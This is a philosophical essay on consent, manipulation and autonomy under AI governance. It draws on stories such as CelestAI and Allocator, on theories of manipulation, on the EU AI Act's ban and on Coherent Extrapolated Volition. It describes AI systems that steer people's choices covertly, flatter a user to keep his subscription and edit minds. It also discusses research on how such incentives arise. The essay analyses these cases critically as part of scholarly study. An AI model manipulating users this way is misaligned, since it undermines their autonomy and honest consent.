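*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes a family of theories that define coercion by comparison, which we can use to ask whether the system has coerced those people. Under these theories, a mugger who demands a woman's wallet coerces her if his demand leaves her worse off than she expected to be, wanted to be or had a right to be. A dealer who asks a high price for a rare book she longs for does not coerce her, because she can walk away with everything she had.

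If the comparison starts on the morning of the offer, CelestAI looks like the dealer, because the hospital has already closed and the offer can only help her. If it starts ten years earlier, before anyone could upload, CelestAI looks more like the mugger, because its offers to other people have left her without the doctors and shops she used to rely on. A problem with the earlier date is that it seems to make many other changes count as coercion too. Cars made life harder for people who kept horses, but few would say that Henry Ford coerced them.

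CelestAI differs from Ford because CelestAI alone makes every offer, foresees how each departure will affect the people who remain, and counts on that effect. It could also easily prevent the harm, since a machine able to turn planets into computers can keep a hospital open. So a system that wants valid consent has to keep refusal bearable, even when only a few people are still refusing. Clark's hopeful vision does at least include machines that look after those who stay behind.

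CelestAI fails to persuade the last human on Earth, and after he dies it takes the planet apart for materials. The consent rule was crude, but it let him keep his own mind to the end, unlike Williamson's inventor. In *MLP*, Gwern reports that readers split about evenly over whether the story describes a utopia or a horrifying dystopia. Readers will probably call it a utopia if they look only at the satisfied ponies, but may not if they look at how the ponies got there.

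Iceman has since played down the story's likeness to real AI. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), he pointed out that language models predict words and have no mechanism for generating and comparing plans. That was a fair description of models at the time, but developers have since trained models to pursue goals over long tasks, so the contrast is less comforting now. The story's lesson about consent doesn't depend on that contrast.

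### "I require a 'Yes'"

In Jamie Wahls's short story *Utopia, LOL?*, published in Strange Horizons in 2017, Charlie wakes from cryonic storage in a distant future where nearly everyone lives as software. Allocator, the AI in charge, proposes a tour of a simulated reality, tells him that he will be in no danger and can return at any time, and asks for his consent. When Charlie says "I suppose so", Allocator apologises and explains that its safety measures prevent it from inferring consent. He tries "Yeah", and it tells him that it needs a "Yes". He says "Yes, then", and it thanks him.

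Allocator insists on the word "yes" but is relaxed about everything else. People say "Yes, then" when a form won't accept their first answer, and it expresses no more willingness than "I suppose so". Charlie has just asked whether there is a way out of the room, and his guide, Kit, has pointed to the upload table. Charlie doesn't know that the tour will start by turning him into a bird. When he finds out, he screams, and afterwards he asks for another guide, but Allocator refuses. Kit, who has long dealt with such requests, wonders who still listens to contracts before agreeing to them.

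The second request is much better. Charlie has spent ten years in an elvish village out of Tolkien, grown bored and decided that he wants to be useful. Allocator asks him to pilot a probe to nearby stars, and tells him that he will be alone and has a one in five chance of never returning. Kit then works out that Allocator woke Charlie for this purpose and steered him through the bird world and the village so that boredom would make him want to go. She tells Charlie, Allocator confirms all of it, and he still consents.

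That is more than CelestAI ever gives anyone before asking, and it arguably meets every condition in Faden and Beauchamp's list except the last. Voluntariness is in doubt because Allocator predicted the ten years and probably also knew how Charlie would react to Kit's revelation. Charlie could still use the confession, even if the speaker knew it would make no difference. But as Kit points out ("Well sure, you think that *now*!"), he can judge the ten years only by the wishes they gave him.

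Kit's position is worse. The hangar once held many probes and is now almost empty, and she realises that she has guided a long line of people like Charlie to the same decision. Each time, she then agreed to let Allocator seal off the memory. She consents again at the end of the story because she wants to give people the stars. Her reason is generous and seems sincere, but she can't learn from the earlier occasions, so the question is new to her every time Allocator asks it.

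### Asking until the answer is yes

A system doesn't need Allocator's foresight if it can keep asking. Suppose a woman has a 10 percent chance of agreeing each time the system asks, regardless of her earlier answers. The chance that she refuses twenty times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so there is an 88 percent chance that she will have agreed by then. Her chance of having agreed passes one half at the seventh request. Even if she had only a 1 percent chance of agreeing each time and the system asked once a day, the chance that she would agree within a year would be 97 percent.

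People differ, and some would refuse however often they were asked. If half the population has a 20 percent chance of agreeing each time and the other half has none, the first request still succeeds with 10 percent of people, but repeated requests can never persuade more than half. The table compares these cases with a rule that requires two separate agreements, again assuming that each answer is independent.

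| Approaches | Everyone has a 10% chance each time | Half have a 20% chance, half never agree | 10% chance each time, but each approach needs two yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 18% |

The problem is that a yes to uploading is permanent, while a no lasts only until the system asks again. An obvious remedy is to make refusals last too, as the American do-not-call register does by letting people refuse most telephone sales calls with a single request. This works against a system that keeps asking, but not against one that waits before it asks. Allocator spent a decade preparing before it asked Charlie about the probe, so a limit of one request per lifetime would not have slowed it down.

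Waiting periods guard against answers that depend on the moment. Oregon's assisted-dying law, as voters first approved it, required a patient to ask aloud twice, at least fifteen days apart, and once in writing. A wait like this lets someone whom CelestAI has plied with drink sober up and say no, and it delays someone with a settled wish by only fifteen days. But it would not have helped Lars in his bad month, when every extra day made the modification more attractive.

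Independent advice can help with that, if the adviser knows what the system has been doing. American hospitals must give a living organ donor an advocate who doesn't work for the recipient's medical team. Kit does this job well in the scene with the probe, when she interrupts the question and explains the trick, but Allocator chose her. When a single system supplies most of what people know, it may be hard to find an adviser it hasn't influenced.

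Reversibility seems the most useful of these safeguards because it relies least on anyone seeing through the system beforehand. Permission to change back is not enough, though, because the altered Lars will never ask to dislike being a pony again. A proper trial would restore his old mind after a month, let him remember how the month felt, and then ask him. CelestAI could surely do that. An upload that destroys the body rules out a full return, which is a reason to demand far more before accepting anyone's consent to it.

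### Choices that nobody can preview

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt consent even when the person asking for it is entirely honest. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say that it is wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try. Paul agrees that you can't understand it beforehand. We can only learn what some experiences are like by having them, as when we taste a new fruit. Some experiences also change what we care about most. Becoming a vampire would fit both descriptions, and Paul thinks having a first child often does too.

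The ordinary way to make a rational decision is to imagine how each outcome would be for you, give it a value, and weight that value by how likely the outcome is. If Paul is right, you can't do the imagining. You don't know what the new life would be like, and the person living it would value things differently. She suggests choosing instead by whether you want to discover who you would become.

Richard Pettigrew replies that not knowing a value is just another uncertainty, which decision theory routinely handles. Say a woman rates her present life at 5. She thinks life as an upload has a 70 percent chance of being worth 8 to her and a 30 percent chance of being worth minus 5. The upload's expected value is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 5, which is 4.1, so she should stay. If her confidence rises to 80 percent, the expected value becomes 5.4, and she should go. Elizabeth Harman similarly argues that people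 can rely on what others tell them. A couple who have never had children can learn a lot by asking parents.

Both replies work better for parenthood than for uploading. Most people would have to get the 70 percent from those who have already uploaded. Parents remember life without children and often disagree about what they lost by having them. CelestAI has altered its ponies' tastes as well as their bodies, so anyone who asks them what Equestria is like is relying on judgments that CelestAI has shaped.

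## Manipulation and the loss of self-direction

Someone tricked into agreeing to a change hasn't validly consented to it, so defenders of consent need to know what counts as manipulation. Many philosophers think manipulation wrongs people even when nobody is asking for their consent, the result is good and they end up content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic, such as making her feel guilty about letting her friends down, to stop her. Most people would think he did the right thing on balance, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help her. This suggests that something counts against his method apart from its result.

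If that is right, it also counts against a governing system that gets people to eat well and save money by playing on their insecurities, even if they become healthier and richer.

### What manipulative methods have in common

The common idea that manipulation bypasses reason leaves out peer pressure, which is a standard example of manipulation. A boy whose friends mock him until he smokes has thought about it quite clearly and decided that he can't stand the mockery. The idea best fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message flashes on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice and people buy a Coke without considering whether they are thirsty. (Real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work nearly so well.) Widening the idea to cover every influence that isn't a rational argument would include too much. A woman who wears a smart suit to an interview would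 then be manipulating the panel, because a suit is hardly evidence of how she will work.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. For example, Shakespeare's Iago plants a handkerchief and drops hints. Othello still reasons, but this misleading evidence leads him to believe falsely that his wife is unfaithful and to feel a murderous jealousy that nothing she has done could justify.

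Nagging is harder for Noggle to explain. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times tires his parents out without giving them any false beliefs or unsuitable feelings. Noggle replied in a 2025 book that such pressure also induces a mistake, because the parents act against their better judgement. Sometimes they do, but in other cases a quiet evening may really be worth the price of a phone to them, and giving in is then not a mistake.

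Noggle's early version has another awkward consequence because it depends on what the influencer regards as faulty. A preacher who sincerely believes in hell and terrifies children with it would not be manipulating them, and neither would an AI system that frightened people about a danger it had miscalculated. Other philosophers therefore ask whether the belief or emotion really is faulty, which requires someone to know whether it is.

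In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. One of their cases is advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers. A girl who sees an advertisement for diet pills an hour after a humiliating message from a friend will notice the advertisement, but she has no way of knowing that software timed it to follow the message. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, published the same year, adds that online manipulators target weaknesses in how people make decisions.

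Guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation is hidden influence. A mother sighs that she will be fine on her own at Christmas. Her son knows exactly what she is doing and why, and he books the train anyway. Because he knows her intentions, the example also counts against some defenders' reply that the manipulator's intentions, at least, are hidden.

Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, accepts that manipulation can be open but argues that it is always careless. A manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason to do what he wants. The mother, Iago and the diet-pill advertiser all fit this description. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaced "careless" with "indifferent", because people kept picturing someone lazy when many manipulators plan carefully. He thinks the idea also explains people who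 share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not want anyone to believe the story, so they aren't exactly deceiving people, but they also didn't choose it because it was true.

Klenk's account seems to cover too much. A nurse who hums to calm a frightened patient doesn't care whether humming gives him a reason to relax, and few people would call that manipulation. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts many small kindnesses of this sort as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. But if he is right, calling something manipulative is no longer an objection to it.

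In 1978, Joel Rudinow suggested that people manipulate someone by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers nearly all the clear cases, but it doesn't explain what the two methods have in common. A regulator may not need that explanation, since it can forbid both.

### Levers

Irving helped Tonya, so harm can't fully explain what is wrong with manipulation. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the person. This explains why people often feel insulted when they discover that someone has manipulated them, even if they have lost nothing.

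A more common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to direct her life by values that are in some sense her own. Sarah Buss doubts this, pointing out that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that people who value their autonomy wouldn't want to eliminate all manipulation, since falling in love usually involves a lot of it. One reply is that a person acting on false information chooses freely but is less able to get what she wants. Tonya's case is difficult for both sides because Irving interfered with her thinking for an evening to protect a decision that was entirely hers.

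### Beth wakes up hard-working

Theories of autonomy differ on whether it matters where a person's values came from. Harry Frankfurt, whose example of an idle brain device served to defend the God Machine, thought it didn't. In 1971 he compared two drug addicts with the same craving. The first hates his craving and wants to act on his wish to stop. The second is glad to have his and would renew it if it faded. He held that the first addict is driven against his will by a desire he doesn't identify with, while the second takes the drug because he truly wants to. Philosophers call such theories structural because they make autonomy depend on how a person's desires fit together now.

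Historical theories of autonomy also consider how a person came to have her desires. John Christman argued in 1991 that a desire is autonomous if the person wouldn't have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process, as long as she is reasonably consistent and nothing is impairing her ability to reflect. A woman might realise that she loves opera because her father took her every month, and be pleased. If she learned that her loyalty to a political party came from a year of messages timed for the evenings when she was lonely, she would probably feel differently about the party.

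Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the case that most clearly separates the two approaches. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers in the same department. Ann works extremely long hours because, after many years and much reflection, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth has other interests and publishes less. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he has psychologists find out what drives Ann. Brainwashers then secretly give Beth the same values and remove the ones that compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to work, and when she reflects on her new priorities, she approves of them completely.

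On Frankfurt's view, Beth is now as autonomous as Ann, because her desires fit together just as well. Mele thinks she plainly isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess and revise her own values and left her with values she can't get rid of. Christman would presumably agree, since the old Beth would have fought the process. But the new Beth may be grateful to the dean, and Christman has to explain why her opinion doesn't count. His best answer is that the brainwashing also damaged her ability to judge what was done to her.

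Frankfurt held to his view, writing in 2002 that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character and that she would be responsible for what she did with it, since circumstances beyond our control have made all of us what we are. Frankfurt could still condemn the dean for what he did to Beth that night, but not on the grounds that she is less self-directed the next morning.

On a structural theory, an AI system that gave Beth only half of Ann's values would reduce her autonomy, because she would be torn between work and her old life. If the system then gave her the rest, her autonomy would return. The theory therefore implies that a more thorough edit does less lasting damage to autonomy, which makes it a poor guide to what such a system may do. Historical theories avoid this implication.

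### Nobody chose their upbringing

Historical theories also have a problem, because nobody's values began with a free choice. David Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, points out that people govern their lives by their values, but might not have had any values without their culture, family and friends. Ann may love philosophy because of a teacher she was assigned at fifteen. If she had to choose her values before they could be her own, she would have needed earlier values to choose by, and still earlier ones to choose those.

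Mele answers that a person can be autonomous without having chosen her values, as long as nobody bypassed the abilities she already had for controlling her own mind. A three-year-old has few such abilities to bypass, and as she grows up she can question what her parents taught her and drop some of it. Beth was an adult with all of these abilities, and the dean deliberately bypassed them. Under Mele's theory, people who arrange their own bypassing can still be autonomous, such as Douglas's man who set his television to flash pictures of poverty at him.

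Skinner was still wrong to argue that planned influence is acceptable because something will shape people anyway. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones can't avoid bumping into people in a packed subway car, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a job rival out of the door just as it closes.

Mele's answer protects adults much better than children. Huxley's infants had no developed judgement for the nurses to bypass, so Mele's condition doesn't obviously forbid what the nurses did. Mele could reply that the conditioning left the infants with aversions they can never shed. Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which adults must protect until the children can exercise it. That right would forbid the conditioning more directly. Without a principle like this, an AI system could avoid the objection by starting with newborns.

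### The tearful dog

Iago and the dean know what they are doing, but much of software's influence on people comes from automatic selection. Suppose a company's software tests two hundred versions of a cancellation page on its customers. The version that keeps the most subscribers shows a crying cartoon dog, so the software shows that version to everyone, even though nobody at the company decided to make customers feel guilty.

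Even human manipulators don't always have a clear intention. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she has no conscious wish to. Philosophers who insist on intention can call the dog "manipulation-like", but the distinction will matter little to the customer.

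*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which Carroll wrote with different colleagues, divides the question into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of how a system's choices affect its reward. If a path runs from the choice through the user's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to change the user's mind. The cancellation page has such a path, since customers who feel guilty keep paying. The incentive tends to grow with a system's persuasive ability, because a system that can hardly influence anyone gains little by trying, while one that can do it easily will often benefit.

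In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) define intent without requiring consciousness: a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes a systematic pattern from a fluke. The dog is a borderline case, because the software kept it for its effect but never modelled why it worked. A chatbot clearly meets the definition if it reasons that a user is lonely and then tells him his friends there will miss him if he cancels.

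Covertness is how unaware people are of the way a system is trying to change them. Customers can see the dog, but don't know that the page showing it beat 199 others. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman consider covertness a useful sign of manipulation but warn against relying on it, since some manipulation is open. The harm here is small, perhaps another month's fee. A page that used the same dog to stop people from cancelling their health insurance by mistake would do no harm.

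*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on a tool for exposing manipulative chatbots, uses a narrower definition, on which an AI system manipulates when it covertly steers someone towards an objective that it hides from them. This suits an experiment in which researchers give a chatbot a secret goal. It would probably not count the dog as manipulation, because everyone knows that a company wants to keep its customers. On Klenk's account the dog clearly counts, since the software selected pages by how many people stayed and ignored whether they had any reason to. That account also points to whoever set the software up to select on that basis alone, who could have acted differently.

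### Comparing four influences

The accounts of manipulation often disagree about whether a particular influence is manipulative, so it helps to compare them on four cases. A patient tutor explains fractions until a girl understands them and can check her own answers. An employer enrols workers in a pension unless they tick a box to opt out. A chatbot learns that a lonely man wants to be a great novelist, and praises his dull manuscript because praise keeps him subscribing. A system makes a man more generous by altering his neurons overnight without telling him.

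| Influence | Bypasses reason? | Faulty mental state? | Hidden? | Indifferent to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient tutor | No | No | No | No |
| Pension default | Partly, since it relies on inertia | No, unless workers mistake it for advice | No, if the form is clear | Usually |
| Fitted flattery | No, he reasons from a false premise | Yes | The praise is open but its purpose isn't | Yes |
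| Silent neural edit | Yes | Not if his new generosity is appropriate | Yes | Yes |

Only the tutor's conduct is non-manipulative on every account. That would change if her employer paid her by the hour and she started making the lessons slightly confusing. The pension default is manipulative on Klenk's account if the employer chose it only because it works, but the employer could easily make it less manipulative by explaining on the form why most people benefit from a pension.

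The neural edit gives the strangest result, because on Noggle's account it may not be manipulation. The man ends up with no false beliefs, and his concern for others is suitable. Philosophers usually separate everyday manipulation from the wholesale reprogramming of a mind, and Noggle's account suits the everyday kind. Mele's theory explains the objection to the edit much better, since the man never had a chance to consider the change and may be unable to undo it. The flattered novelist's case is nearly the opposite, because the chatbot clearly manipulates him but one honest reader could correct his mistake.

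### Chosen blindness and engineered charm

In Ted Chiang's story *Liking What You See: A Documentary* (2002), a speech is more manipulative than a direct change to the brain. The change is a reversible treatment called calliagnosia, or calli. People who have it see faces clearly and can tell them apart, but no longer react to them as beautiful or ugly. Students at Pembleton, a fictional university, are about to vote on whether everyone there should have the treatment, as a way to end discrimination based on looks.

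Tamera, a first-year student, grew up with calli because her parents sent her to a school that required it. She has it switched off when she turns eighteen and is delighted to learn that she is pretty. Other students argue that beauty is one of life's pleasures, or that calli hides a prejudice instead of curing it. Shortly before the vote, a campaign group broadcasts an extraordinarily moving speech against the proposal, which fails. It then emerges that cosmetics companies paid for the campaign, and that software had adjusted the speaker's voice, expressions and gestures to make her as persuasive as possible. Tamera decides to have her calli switched back on.

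Calli bypasses reason as completely as any drug. But an adult who chooses it knows what it does and why she wants it, and can have it reversed, so it fits both Christman's and Mele's theories. The speech reached its audience through ordinary sight and hearing. They all knew they were watching a political broadcast, but they couldn't know that their trust in the speaker came from the software. The speech is manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account and on Klenk's, and on Noggle's too if the trust was undeserved. So we can't tell whether someone was manipulated or respected just by asking whether her brain was altered or she was spoken to.

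In Chiang's story, calli isn't always a free choice. Tamera's parents chose it for her, and the proposal would have imposed it on the students who voted against it. Telling the audience about the software also might not have stopped it from influencing them, since people who know that a film score is designed to make them cry still cry.

### The European ban

The European Union has made some AI manipulation illegal. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the article. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions. The ban applies only if all four hold and a plausible causal link connects them.

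The first condition is that someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers the companies that build systems and the organisations that deploy them, including the police. It doesn't cover research before release, and the Act doesn't apply to national security.

The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice. The Act doesn't define purposefully manipulative techniques, but the Commission understands them as techniques that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. They typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. A system may have learned it from its training data or because the people rating its answers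 rewarded it, and the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper on this point. Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider took suitable precautions. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A chatbot that simply gets a fact wrong usually isn't using a deceptive technique.

The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The authorities normally consider the average member of the group the system is aimed at, but if the manipulation is tailored to one person, they can consider that person instead.

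Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot pushes users into strenuous exercise without rest or water, and someone has a heart attack. This would be illegal even if the provider only wanted people to be fit. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, so a government could break this law without being fined.

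Tegan Cohen (2023) compared an earlier draft of the Act with Susser and colleagues' definition and found that the draft correctly targeted hidden influence and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but was badly designed in other respects. The final version's reasoning is still closest to their account, since it mainly targets influence that people can't see and so can't resist. But a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) extends the ban to influence that people notice but can't control or resist. This covers some forms of pressure, so the law's scope resembles that of Rudinow's untidy definition.

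The harm condition is the main difference between the law and the philosophers' view that the method matters whatever its result. A chatbot that manipulated Tonya into staying away from her partner would be legal under this article. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the law also permits emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate, and a music service that detects people's moods and picks songs to match while avoiding too much depressing material. The flattered novelist could complain only if he suffered significant harm, for example by giving up his job, and even then he might struggle to prove it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that significant harm will be difficult to show for chatbots, and the Commission admits that psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure.

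A system that secretly edited people's minds to make them content with its rule would probably meet the first three conditions, because it would be using a hidden technique to distort their decisions. But the authorities would also have to explain what significant harm it had done to people who were healthy, cheerful and no poorer. The authorities might have to rely instead on other European laws, such as those on data protection and fundamental rights, which still apply to practices the AI Act doesn't ban.

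## Shaping people only in ways they would endorse on reflection

The authorities could judge the edit better if they knew what those cheerful people would have thought of it beforehand, given the facts and time to consider them. People who would have been appalled have a complaint even if nobody can measure any harm. Defenders of reflective endorsement want a system to serve the values people would hold if they knew more and thought better, and some would let it encourage those values too. Williamson's inventor endorsed his operation only afterward, which doesn't count because the approval has to come from a better-informed version of the man he was before it.

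The view doesn't require an outsider to list what is good for a person. It also doesn't depend on whether they said yes, so it can protect people like Lars, who agreed while drunk.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Richard Brandt gave one of the first detailed versions of this idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He asked which of a person's desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Suppose a man has dreaded dogs since one bit him when he was four. If the dread would fade once he had thought often enough about how few dogs bite, it is irrational in Brandt's sense. Brandt wanted the change to come from the facts alone, so nobody may encourage it with praise, rewards, prestige or a soothing atmosphere, and this rules out most of the methods a governing system could use.

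In 1986, Peter Railton added an adviser, who is a better-informed version of the person being advised. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. His adviser, Lonnie-Plus, knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie's good is whatever Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which in this case is clear fluids. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself doesn't matter, because his needs are different. He already knows everything, so he wouldn't want a library card for himself, but he could still see why Lonnie needs one.

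What a person would endorse on reflection depends on when the idealisation starts. In the case of the hospital cleaner whose wish for a nursing course the system deleted, an idealised version of her as she was last year would probably recommend the course. An idealised version of her as she is today would know all about nursing and about the deletion, but that knowledge may not bring the wish back. So a system that edits people first and consults their idealised selves afterwards can still obtain their endorsement.

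### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent machine's goal should be what humanity as a whole would want under idealised conditions. Tarleton (2010), in a report also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains that this is attractive because programmers wouldn't have to choose a moral theory. The machine would work out which goals people would want it to have after reflection.

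In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to take box B. The machine is supposed to do much more than correct factual mistakes like this one. It should predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In another example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, when the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded, so the murder is not part of his volition.

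Yudkowsky uses "distance" for the gap between Fred and his extrapolated self. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with his extrapolated self's conclusion once someone explained it. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance, he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Two other possible problems with the prediction are "spread", where Fred might turn out in many different ways, and "muddle", where he would complain whether or not he got what he asked for.

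All three should make the machine cautious, especially about pushing people towards something. Suppose our remote future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

The machine would extrapolate the volition of everyone alive, then about six billion people. Yudkowsky rejected starting with the wisest or kindest, because whoever defined wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. He also wanted people extrapolated together because a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, so a machine that extrapolated the baby alone might turn it into a brilliant infant. Using the wider population's volition would avoid that, although other people would then decide the baby's future.

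People would still disagree, and Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of their preferences to count as well as the number of people who held them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. (Before he finished writing, he began to worry that such rules would be too hard to change later, and moved them out of the machine's starting instructions.) Where humanity's course was unpredictable, the machine should keep options open. If people turned out to want nothing in common, it should shut down safely instead of inventing an answer.

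He hoped that knowledge would remove many disagreements, and that kind wishes would add up while hatreds cancelled out. But he admitted that if four fifths of humanity remained selfish even after reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the rest. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights, since he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He would allow at most a Last Judge, who would review the predicted outcome and approve it or stop the machine.

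The judge would be better qualified than later citizens in one way, since the machine wouldn't yet have governed him. But his horror might be a poor guide, because a judge who stopped everything that shocked him would lock in the prejudices of his time. Yudkowsky points out that many American abolitionists of 1800 would have found the interracial marriages of 2000 disgusting.

### Predicting a change and causing it

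This proposal doesn't require the machine to change Fred's values. Yudkowsky thought the machine would hurt people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophy. He was stricter about human rulers, and wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested.

Suppose a system predicts that Owen, a sheep farmer, would come to think that killing animals is wrong if he spent ten years reading and talking about it. The system could act on this prediction by creating other jobs in his valley, in case he wants one later. It could offer him books on the subject. Or it could alter his brain tonight so that he wakes up already believing it.

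If the system offers Owen the books and its prediction is wrong, he will read them and go on sending lambs to market, and anyone can see the mistake. If it alters his brain, the prediction comes true even if it was wrong, because the same method could have convinced him of something ridiculous. A system that makes people match its predictions therefore destroys the evidence that could have corrected it. Owen would also have the conclusion without the ten years, so he might be unable to explain it to a neighbour or notice where it stopped applying. Even if he would approve of the new belief, he might well object to acquiring it overnight, so the system would need him to endorse the method as well.

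A defender of the edit could reply that lambs would be harmed during those ten years. That may be a good reason to act, but it would be just as strong if Owen were never going to agree.

### One adviser for every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that nobody could do the job Railton gives the adviser. To rank the lives open to a woman, the adviser has to know what each would be like. If some experiences have to be lived to be understood, as Paul later argued about becoming a vampire, descriptions won't be enough, and the adviser would have to live each life in turn. But the earlier lives would change how the adviser experienced the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what else the world has to offer. Someone who came to that life from a career in Manhattan could learn to milk cows and say the prayers, but not what it is like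 never to have known anything else.

The adviser could perhaps forget each life before starting the next and get all the memories back at the end, but she would still need a standard for choosing between them. She would remember devoting one life to prayer and spending another thinking prayer a waste of time. More memories wouldn't help her choose, because each comes with its own standard for judging the others.

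Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, notes that Rosati insists a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A shy woman may love working alone in an archive partly because she is shy. To know firsthand what a trial lawyer enjoys, her adviser would need a taste for confrontation that she has never had. An adviser who could appreciate every possible life would have to keep changing temperament, and it becomes unclear why the shy woman should treat the adviser's advice as coming from herself.

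David Velleman pointed out in a 1988 paper on Brandt that a fact can be presented vividly in more than one way. A photograph of a starving child and a table of deaths by district can both be accurate, and they may leave the same person wanting different things.

These objections matter little in Lonnie's case, where the adviser needs to know only one fact about milk, and most everyday uses of idealisation are similar. The objections become serious when a governing system decides whether the children of Owen's valley should grow up as farmers or leave for the city. The system would be comparing whole lives, each of which would teach the children to value different things, and Sobel and Rosati think no single adviser can make that comparison.

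### Ideal selves that disagree

Joe Carlsmith's objection would remain even if somebody could build the adviser. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy (Carlsmith, 2021). It wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something he can't understand. He would rather have a world of happy puppies, and it tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has discovered something wonderful or gone wrong. The view he is examining holds that things are valuable for a person only because her ideal self would value them, so there may be no fact about which has happened. If several versions of him could count as the ideal one, nothing further decides between them.

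A smaller example is a novel that contains no false statements and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. His ideal self is an egoist if he must read the novel to count as fully informed, but an altruist if reading it counts as brainwashing. He would probably call it brainwashing now, but after finishing it he would call it an education.

Someone has to choose the procedure for reflection, and Carlsmith finds problems with every way of choosing it. Requiring only "full information" leaves too much open. A person's present views about how to reflect may be confused or mistaken, which is the reason for idealising them. Asking which procedure the person's ideal self would choose is circular, because many procedures produce people who approve of the procedure they went through. For example, a skilled brainwasher could turn someone into a person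 who cares only about paperclips and is glad to have been brainwashed.

Carlsmith still thinks reflection can rule some things out. He doubts that any plausible ideal version of himself would want to torture cats or spend his life eating bricks, so he can be confident that those things would be mistakes for him. A governing system can reasonably refuse, on the same grounds, to push people towards anything that nearly all their better-informed selves would reject. It has much less authority to choose among futures that some of those selves would welcome and others wouldn't. Yudkowsky was relaxed about having several such endpoints ("okay. Whatever."), as long as people ended up somewhere nice. But if the system moves people to one of them, it makes a choice that their own reflection left open.

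### Nadia hears two arguments

Nadia has £10,000 to give to strangers in desperate need or to struggling relatives, and she thinks each group should get half. One argument is that pain matters just as much when it happens far away, so £8,000 should go to the strangers. Another is that part of loving people is putting them first, so only £2,000 should go to the strangers.

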